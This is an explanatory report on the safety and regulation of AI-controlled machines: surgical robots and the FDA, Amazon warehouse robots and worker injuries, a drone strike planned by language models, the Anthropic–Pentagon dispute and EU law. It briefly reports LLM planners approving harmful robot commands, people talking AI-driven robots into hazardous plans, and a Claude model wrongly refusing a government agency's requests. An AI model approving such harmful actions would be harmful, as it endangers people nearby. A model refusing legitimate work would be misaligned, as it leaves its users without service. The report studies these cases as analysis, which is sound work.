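Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about AI devices on an FDA list, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because they usually mean that a company has acknowledged a defect. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But a company may recall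 an AI device for a fault unrelated to its AI.

There is little public evidence of harm from surgical robots' own decisions. None of the injuries that Reuters describes involved a machine that chose and made a movement by itself. The main reason is probably that few machines in hospitals do this, and those few follow plans that a surgeon has reviewed. The record therefore provides almost no evidence of how safe a robot like the one in the gallbladder experiment would be in a living patient.

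### Clearance by similarity to an older device

The FDA treats all 49 surgical robots in Lee and colleagues' review as moderate-risk devices. Of these, 44 reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The makers of the other five had no suitable older device to cite, so their robots went through a separate risk assessment called De Novo. Once a device passes, makers of later devices can cite it.

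Makers can often show equivalence without testing the device on patients. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical data, including all three at level 3. The procedure saves money and time when a company changes a handle or a motor. It works less well for a long series of changes, a problem known as "predicate creep". If each new version kept 90% of the previous design, the tenth would keep only about 35% of the original ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

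Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the rules by citing older devices that had no AI. He doubts that this can ensure the new devices are safe. Lee and colleagues also found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that did not appear in the FDA's summaries.

The strictest procedure, premarket approval, would require much more evidence for robots at levels 4 and 5. Lee and colleagues warn that its cost could keep smaller companies out. Delay can also harm patients, since a forecast cited by Hansen and colleagues puts the US shortage of general surgeons at about 20,000 by 2030.

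Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. But current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers.

### Software that changes after clearance

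Regulators authorise a device as its maker submits it, but an AI model can change afterwards. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed* (2026) reports that researchers at King's College London want new licensing routes and closer monitoring for surgical robots that use AI, and want surgeons to remain the main decision-makers.

The FDA's main tool for handling changes to AI devices after authorization is the predetermined change control plan. In its application, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A plan might let it retrain an image-recognition model on data from more patients, provided the new version passes an agreed accuracy test. The surgeons' society SAGES noted in a 2025 white paper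 that the agency had issued final guidance on these plans, and that the existing device classes were designed for products with fixed functions.

This is stricter than the oversight of robotaxis, whose software NHTSA does not approve in advance. But the company still runs the tests, and they cover only effects someone anticipated, so they could miss a side effect like the one Waymo's August 2025 update had on how its cars behaved around school buses.

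In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on the information that makers of surgical robots should submit. It includes advice on instrument control, system delays, cybersecurity, clinical data and training, according to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026). The draft excludes autonomous robots, although some of its advice may be relevant to them, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2 and 3 December. Another federal health agency has offered up to $175.3 million over five years to develop autonomous robots, including some that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

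The FDA is considering a competence test, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, for devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency may accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would be a bad change if the monitoring consisted only of adverse-event reports.

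Better data may become available. On 3 December the nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in American hospitals over 12 months and publish the results. If ECRI records how often hospitals use each device and how often it fails, the FDA could calculate the rates that were missing in the TruDi case. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027.

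## Warehouse and factory robots

Factory robots often make even fewer decisions than surgical ones, but a very simple one can still kill someone. On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, gripped a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. Robots can also hurt people without touching them, by bringing goods so fast that workers strain themselves keeping up. Those injuries are less serious but probably much more common, and they are harder to trace to a machine.

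### The death in Goseong

An industrial robot killed a South Korean man in his forties who worked for a company that installs robots. He had come to check the sensor of the machine, which lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) gave the first explanation, from the news agency Yonhap, that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box.

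The police soon gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of the local investigation, Kang Jin-gi, said the robot had no advanced AI and only moved boxes. A second officer, speaking anonymously, said security footage showed the man approaching the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. He denied that the robot had confused a person with a box.

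If he was right, the sensor worked, and the machine detected a box and moved to pick it up. Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg, but this machine apparently had no label for people. The safeguard that would have stopped the arm while someone was within reach either failed or was missing.

Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine. Human error doesn't explain much, because a technician who is testing a box sensor has a good reason to hold a box in front of it. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reports that problems with the sensor had already delayed the test by two days. It is more useful to ask why the arm could move with enough force to kill during a test. The police gave these accounts two days after the death, while they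 were still looking for defects, so their explanation was provisional.

In March 2023 a robot at a car parts factory in Gunsan, South Korea, crushed and seriously injured a worker who was examining it. A fence gives little protection in such cases because the worker has gone inside it on purpose.

Deaths like this are rare. The Independent cites a study in the American Journal of Industrial Medicine that found at least 41 deaths involving industrial robots in the United States from 1992 to 2017, or about 1.6 a year. More than 5,000 Americans die at work in a typical year. The count is a minimum because it includes only deaths whose records mention a robot. It also ends before most of today's mobile warehouse robots arrived. Researchers cannot calculate the risk per worker from it without knowing how many hours people spent near robots.

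### How Amazon directs a million robots

Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025, when it had robots at more than 300 sites. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that the company has over 1.5 million employees and expects to more than double its number of robot arms this year. Most of the robots are wheeled platforms. One type, Hercules, slides under a shelving unit and carries it to a worker, who stands in one place and picks out the items.

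A central program gives each robot its tasks, such as taking a particular shelf to a particular workstation. With up to a couple of thousand robots on a floor, they often get in each other's way, so Amazon trained a set of AI models called DeepFleet to forecast the traffic. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, compares four designs. The one that did best overall works like this:

1. It takes one robot's position, heading, destination and load, and adds the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor locations and the 100 nearest objects.
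2. From these and the robot's last few moves, it predicts the next one: drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait.
3. A simpler program applies the predictions one robot at a time. If another robot has already reserved the space, the robot waits.
4. The cycle repeats until the model has simulated the next minute of traffic.

Amazon's researchers tested the models on a week of records from seven floors that they had kept out of the training data. The best design forecast the share of travel time that robots lose to congestion with an error of 3.4%, which would mean a forecast of 19.3% or 20.7% if the true share was 20%. A design that treated the floor as an image was off by 187%.

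Amazon has been inconsistent about whether DeepFleet directs robot traffic or only forecasts it. At the start of its technical explanation, Amazon says the models can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, making the robots 10% more efficient. At the end, it describes congestion forecasts as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. In its June announcement, Amazon had promised a 10% improvement in travel time, which is a different measure. The paper tests only predictions, so the 10% is a company figure that no published experiment supports.

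If trips became 10% shorter, the same robots could make up to 11% more of them ($1/0.9 \approx 1.11$). Amazon could then run fewer robots or bring more shelves to each worker. Managers make that choice when they set targets. A shared coordinator also creates a risk that many robots will fail together, though robots that stop inside a warehouse fence would delay parcels without blocking ambulances.

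### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

An operations manager in Texas told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night picking products in a traditional Amazon warehouse. At a robotic site, robots bring the shelves to the worker and a light shows which bin to use. The work is physically lighter but can be much faster. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, summarised in Carrier Management (2020), found that Amazon expected workers to pick about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones. At 400 an hour, a worker reaches for an item every 9 seconds, without the walking that used to rest the arms in between.

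Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied how warehouse robots affect injuries in an April 2025 paper in ILR Review. They compared Amazon's robotic and conventional fulfilment centres, drawing partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work, as with a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no absence.

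The robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) adds that non-severe injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as the winter holidays and Amazon's Prime Day sale. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as at conventional sites. Nobody verified the posts, though they fit the timing of the injuries. Because the increase depended so much on order volume, the presence of robots alone probably does not explain it.

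Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on the mix. If a share $s$ of injuries at a conventional centre are severe, the total changes by

$$-0.40\,s + 0.77\,(1-s)$$

which is positive unless $s$ is above about 66%. With an even split, 100 injuries become about 118, of which 30 are severe instead of 50. Someone who considers a severe injury at least twice as bad as a non-severe one would still prefer the robotic centre.

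The study compared warehouses that differed in more than their robots, so it can't prove that robots caused any particular injury. It also predates DeepFleet, Amazon's newer software, so it can't show whether that software has sped up or slowed down the work.

### Amazon's figures and its critics'

Other analyses of the same years seem to contradict the favorable part of this result. Reveal found that injury rates were 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put the rate at robotic sites in 2019 at 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers. OnLabor reports that this was 54% higher than the rate at the other sites.

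The analyses conflict partly because they define serious injuries differently. The coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or moves to lighter duties, so it includes many cases that Burtch and his colleagues call non-severe. By the formula above, this difference alone could produce a 54% rise only if injuries that caused absences made up about a fifth of the serious injuries at conventional sites. If their share was larger, the analyses must also differ in some other way, such as which buildings they compared. Amazon also disputed Reveal's "serious injury" category, arguing that the time off it grants for recovery inflated the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020).

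Amazon told GeekWire that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid) than its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that caused lost working time. It did not give the number of sites or the figures for earlier years, so outsiders can't tell whether robotic sites had improved or whether the comparison covered different kinds of building.

Since then the company has mostly cited its overall trend. Amazon reports that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell 43% in the six years to 2025, and its rate of injuries with lost time fell 70%. In its US warehouses the rates fell 39% and 79%, so the share of recordable injuries that led to lost time fell by about two thirds. These figures don't separate robotic from conventional sites. Injuries may have become milder. Amazon may also have given more injured people light work instead of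 sending them home, which would reduce lost-time injuries without making injuries less severe. This could also have affected the academic study's results if robotic centres had more light work to offer.

Critics compare Amazon's injury rates with those of other companies instead of with its own past rates. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated from federal data in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was nearly twice that of other warehouse companies. Infobae reports that a Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders concluded that Amazon's warehouses had 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon has called such comparisons misleading because they leave out similar work at companies such as Walmart and UPS. Both sides' numbers can be right, since a company can improve a great deal and still be worse than its competitors, but neither comparison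 isolates the effect of robots.

### Fences, speed limits and force limits

Engineers have better tools against collisions than against strain, and the oldest is a fence. At the Amazon warehouse in Texas that GeekWire visited, Hercules robots run behind fences, and technicians who go inside wear vests whose radio signal stops any robot nearby. A robot arm that stacks containers on pallets, much the same job as the robot in Goseong did, stands behind a light curtain and stops if someone breaks the beams.

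Without a fence, the robot can slow down or stop as a person approaches. It needs to begin stopping while the person is still at least this far away:

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $T_r$ the system's reaction time, $T_s$ the arm's braking time and $B$ its braking distance. Engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. An arm that moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds needs about 0.9 metres. If a heavier load doubles the braking time, the arm needs about 1.5 metres.

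For robots that work within touching distance, the engineer limits the force of a collision. Treating the body as a spring of stiffness $k$, the peak force from a moving mass $m$ at speed $v$ is about

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

so halving the speed halves the force, and four times the mass doubles it. The shape of whatever hits the person matters as well, because a force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cut if the gripper holds a blade.

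All of this works only if someone knows beforehand how far the arm reaches, how fast it stops and what it might be carrying. If an arm repeats one cycle, an engineer can measure those things once, and workers learn where it is safe to stand. A robot that plans each movement afresh may take an untested path with a load of unknown weight. Amazon's Sparrow arm uses AI to recognise hundreds of millions of products, and its Proteus vehicles drive among employees without a fence.

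The usual safeguard is a separate controller that enforces fixed limits, as in the rabbit trial. Simple sensors can check the robot's speed and force and whether it has entered a forbidden area. But when the danger depends on what an object is, the safety controller also has to recognise objects, and it can make the same mistakes as the model whose errors it is meant to catch.

### The 2025 standard and US law

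In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011. One part applies to companies that make robots and the other to companies that install them in production lines. The new edition adds rules from a separate document for robots that share space with people, including force limits. It also sorts robots into classes with different safety requirements, specifies how reliable their safety functions must be, and adds cybersecurity requirements where tampering could make a robot dangerous.

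The standard mainly covers robot arms. Wheeled warehouse vehicles, which make up most of Amazon's robot fleet, fall under other standards. The standard also does not limit how many items an hour a person may have to handle. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, though such standards can help manufacturers show that they meet the EU's Machinery Regulation.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, had no standard specifically for robots when the revision came out. Its rules usually take years to write, and there is no sign that it added one in 2026. It relies instead on general rules that require employers to guard dangerous machinery, cut the power before maintenance and keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. The power rule has an exception for tests that need the machine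 running, which is when a technician like the one in Goseong is most exposed.

Fewer rules cover the pace of work. Congress repealed OSHA's rule on repetitive strain in 2001, months after it was published, so federal inspectors have to argue that a fast workstation is a recognised hazard. Washington state cited four Amazon sites for making people lift and repeat movements too quickly, and Amazon appealed against the first three citations. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking meal or toilet breaks. The California law applies whether a supervisor or a line of robots sets the pace.

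## General-purpose AI models in control of machines

The robot that killed a man in Goseong only moved boxes, so an engineer could have measured beforehand everywhere its arm might go. A general-purpose AI model can turn an unforeseen instruction into untested movements. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of asking a robot to clean up a spill in the kitchen. The model interprets that room, works out what the speaker wants and makes a plan on the spot.

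In February 2026 the American startup Scout AI showed that general-purpose AI models could plan and carry out a drone strike. That month the Pentagon broke with Anthropic because the company would not allow its Claude models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

### Planners and movement models

One of the two main ways engineers connect a general model to a machine is to use a language model as a planner. The planner works from a list of skills that engineers have already built, such as driving to a point or taking a picture. It reads the instruction and a description of the surroundings, picks a skill and fills in the details. Only ordinary control software runs the motors. It carries out the skill and reports back, and the model picks the next one.

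A vision-language-action model outputs the movements directly, without such a list. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on records that pair instructions with what a robot saw and how it moved.

A planner can do only what its skills allow, which is also a safeguard. If a wheeled robot's only skills are driving, turning and taking pictures, the model can't make it hit anyone with an arm. Engineers can test each skill separately, and a person can read the plan before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model can attempt tasks for which nobody has written a skill, such as picking up a crumpled cloth. But its output is a stream of numbers that nobody can check by eye, and it is least reliable with objects and robot bodies unlike those in its training data. The gallbladder robot combined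 the two approaches, with one model writing the next step in words and another turning the words into movement.

Speed is another reason to combine them. A machine moving at speed $v$ whose controller takes a time $T$ to decide travels

$$d = vT$$

between decisions. If a large model needs two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 30 metres before the next instruction. A flight controller that corrects the course 50 times a second lets it cover only 0.3 metres. Memory matters too. At one byte per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 100 gigabytes, which is hard to fit in a small drone, while one with 10 billion needs about 10. Large models therefore tend to plan, and smaller models or conventional programs steer.

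### How well the models judge physical situations

In October 2025 the company Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, a test in which language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner with simple commands such as driving forward, turning and taking a picture. The models had to deliver butter to someone in an office, which included finding the right package and noticing when the person had moved. The best model scored 40%. People who controlled the robot averaged 95%, so most of the gap came from planning and judgement, not from the wheels or the camera. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the newest would probably do better.

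A planner can also choose a harmful goal and carry it out competently. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested several language models on decisions that a robot might face around people, including in security, rescue and household tasks. Some models labelled "mute" people, but not able-bodied people, as untrustworthy. Every model approved at least one command that could seriously harm someone. The approved commands included taking away a person's mobility aid.

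The models only answered in text, so the study does not show how often a working robot would do such things. The models are also several generations old. The mobility-aid example still shows what the usual safeguards would miss. A robot that gently picks up a walking stick and carries it to another room breaks no limit on speed or force, and each skill works as its engineers intended, but the owner may fall without the stick.

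Barez gives a similar example of a robot pouring water from a kettle. The robot tilts the kettle in the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so nobody can judge the movement without knowing what is underneath. Barez and colleagues also found that people can talk AI-controlled robots, including a commercial robot dog, into planning hazardous acts.

Barez wants safeguards that work even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These would prevent many collisions. They would help less with the kettle, because a robot can pour water into a zone while keeping its arm outside. Barez also thinks self-driving cars are a poor guide for regulators, since roads have fixed laws and a home does not. The difference is real, although Waymo's cars broke a clear law about school buses.

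*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how one error can lead to the next. If the model misclassifies an object, it reasons from a false description, and its plan and movements may then be dangerous even if it makes no further mistake. The survey draws on more than 500 papers, but it is mostly about deliberate attacks and defences against them, so it gives little idea of how often these robots go wrong when nobody is attacking them.

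### Scout AI's strike on a truck

Scout AI's demonstration took place at an undisclosed site in central California. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that someone entered a command into the company's system, Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and gave tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and drones. The smaller models sent commands to the software that drove and flew the machines. The ground vehicle went to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them flew into an unarmed truck and exploded.

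Scout AI (2026) adds in its own announcement that Fury submitted its plan to a human commander before acting on it. The two accounts seem to describe the same event.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| The objective | The commander |
| The mission plan | The large model wrote it and the commander approved it |
| Commands to the vehicle and drones | Smaller models on board |
| Recognising the truck | Software on one of the drones |
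| Changes to the plan during the mission | The large model |
| Setting off the explosive | Software, with no person intervening at the time |

Scout AI wrote that a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision". But nobody separately approved the explosion, so the operator was at most on the loop. Neither account makes clear whether the operator could stop the drone in its last seconds. Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* later called the mission "fully autonomous", which also oversimplifies, because a person had approved the plan.

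It is also unclear whether the commander named that truck or only described a type of target. If the commander named the truck, the drones were finding a target a person had selected, much as a standard Molniya follows a target its operator has locked on to. If the commander described only a type of vehicle, the system chose the target itself and fits the broad definition of an autonomous weapon from the Geneva talks.

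Approving a written plan has a real advantage over what the Patriot crew did in 2003. The crew saw one symbol on a screen. A commander who reads a plan in ordinary language can notice that it sends a drone over a village or strikes before friendly troops have left. But the approval covers the plan as it stood at that moment, and Fury adjusts the plan as the situation changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each change has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake that the commander would have caught. After ten changes, the chance of at least one such mistake is

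$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

This hardly matters on an empty range with one truck, but it would matter a great deal on a long mission near civilians. One remedy is to require new approval for changes that affect the target or the area, while letting the software alter routes and timing by itself. That would need a working radio link, but Scout AI advertises Fury as able to operate when communications are poor.

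Fury uses a large model, unlike the drones with small recognition models that Russia, Ukraine and a Swedish startup have tested. According to the company, the model reads each vehicle's documentation and then writes instructions in the format that the vehicle's software accepts. The model therefore acts as a planner in Fury's top layer, although Uncrewed Systems describes the underlying model as a vision-language-action model. This method lets one program command machines from different makers without new code for each, but a machine can move incorrectly if the model misreads its manual. For example, if the model misses that one drone measures altitude in feet and another in metres, it could send both the instruction "100", and the first would fly to about 30 metres and the second to 100 metres.

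Scout AI says that Fury enforces limits on timing, priorities and the authority to act, but does not explain whether a separate program checks those limits or the model that writes the plan checks them itself. Barez's argument for independent safety layers applies strongly here, because a model that misinterprets its orders may also misinterpret its limits.

The demonstration is good evidence that general models can run such a mission, but one success in a test that the company arranged is weak evidence of their reliability. A system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding. Scout AI told reporters that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment. According to Jacobs, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, argues that the United States has to pursue military AI to stay competitive,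 but that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

Scout AI booked $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year, according to Defence Blog. According to OODA Loop's summary of a TechCrunch visit, the company intends to use Fury first for logistics and soon for autonomous weapons, and it builds on existing language models.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

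Whether a general model ends up in a weapon depends partly on the terms under which its developer supplies it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

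The word "lawful" would have done little to restrict weapons, because neither the Pentagon's directive nor any treaty requires a person to approve each target. Under the proposed clause, the Pentagon could have used Claude to select targets and order strikes, as long as its own officials approved the weapon.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with links to foreign adversaries, or invoke a law that lets the government compel essential companies to supply it. The threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the product is both dangerous and necessary.

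Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws in early March.

### Who should decide

Anthropic's main argument was technical. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He presented the limits as based on the developer's knowledge of where its models fail, and wrote that military decisions belonged to the government. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was declining to sell a product for a use it considered unsafe.

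This argument depends on the state of the technology and would weaken if tests showed that a later model made fewer targeting errors than people do. A ban in a contract would still stay in place until Anthropic agreed to lift it. Anthropic's second reason, that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose, does not depend on error rates, but the government had no particular obligation to share it.

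The Pentagon argued that an elected government should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Its most practical objection was that getting an exception could take too long. According to a court declaration by Emil Michael, its technology chief, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about one minute to decide, too little time for such a call. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

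Michael also warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a war. In the litigation, Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that a new version must pass the Pentagon's tests before use. The government offered nothing to rebut this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

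A narrower and more convincing worry is that the next version of Claude might refuse something the Pentagon considers essential, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Claude had already refused requests from a government user, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

Testing helps with this worry only up to a point. If a model wrongly refuses one valid order in 1,000, the chance that a test with 500 orders shows no refusal at all is

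$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

The same calculation applies to a model that wrongly attacks once in 1,000 decisions. The Pentagon feared that a weapon would not fire when it should, while Anthropic feared that one would fire when it shouldn't. Both fears arise because rare behaviour is hard to predict, which is a reason for caution about putting any company's current model in sole charge of a weapon.

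By November, Michael was describing the restrictions more broadly. In television remarks that Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes, he said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two bans that Lin described as the remaining dispute. The same article, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

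### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, on federal procurement |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
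| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and denied it a fair process. The strongest evidence was the government's own behaviour. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin reasoned that officials would have been unlikely to do these things if they believed the company might sabotage their systems. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

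The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns a broader law, which covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The court also gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. In the California case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

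Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter an installed model. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", show that Congress was concerned with hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a security threat for openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the ordinary example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. A drone maker that trained its product not to fire near civilians, and refused to remove that restriction,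 might also be labeled a threat.

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, and the appeals court accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive. But the wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin saw the events as punishment for criticism, while Katsas treated them as a failed negotiation. Katsas had a good point that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. But Hegseth's ban went far beyond ending a contract, and his announcement accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". Both facts support Lin's reading of that part of the government's response.

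Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's permanent injunction against the other measures also stands, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in that case.

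Neither court decided whether a general model is fit to choose targets. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has objected to that use. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". If so, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI much like one it had rejected from Anthropic, though the full contract terms might show that the limits differ. Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo in February.

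Suppliers' terms can keep particular models out of weapons, but Scout AI is already adapting other language models for weapons. A rule that covered every supplier would have to come from the Pentagon or Congress. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses of AI.

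## European and British law on machines that decide

Three European Union laws apply to civilian robots that use AI, but they do not cover weapons like Scout AI's drones. The Machinery Regulation governs how a manufacturer designs a machine and checks it before sale. The AI Act adds duties for AI that lawmakers consider high-risk, and the Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people injured by defective products. Britain has legislated only for road vehicles, with a law that makes a named company responsible for how a car drives.

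### What changed in 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products were due to start in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

It also changed how the Act applies to machinery. Makers of medical devices, including surgical robots, must follow the Act's high-risk rules directly. For cars and aircraft, the EU instead writes matching requirements into the laws that already govern those products. Machinery used to be treated like medical devices but is now treated like cars and aircraft, and the European Commission must add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

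| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive, through national laws | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, including some AI that manages workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

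Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that machinery makers may have no equivalent AI rules until August 2028. The gap is real, but it would exist even if machinery had stayed under the AI Act, because the duties would have started on the same day. Moving machinery out of the Act is still risky, because the Commission has yet to write the new requirements and could produce them late or make them weaker.

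### Who had to assess the robot

Suppose a warehouse in Germany buys a newly made wheeled robot in March 2027. In October the manufacturer sends an update with a new neural network for recognising people. In November the robot mistakes a crouching worker for a box, drives on and breaks her leg.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to assess a robot before selling it. They must identify the dangers in normal use and foreseeable misuse, remove or reduce them, and declare that the robot meets the safety requirements. For most machines, no outsider has to check this work.

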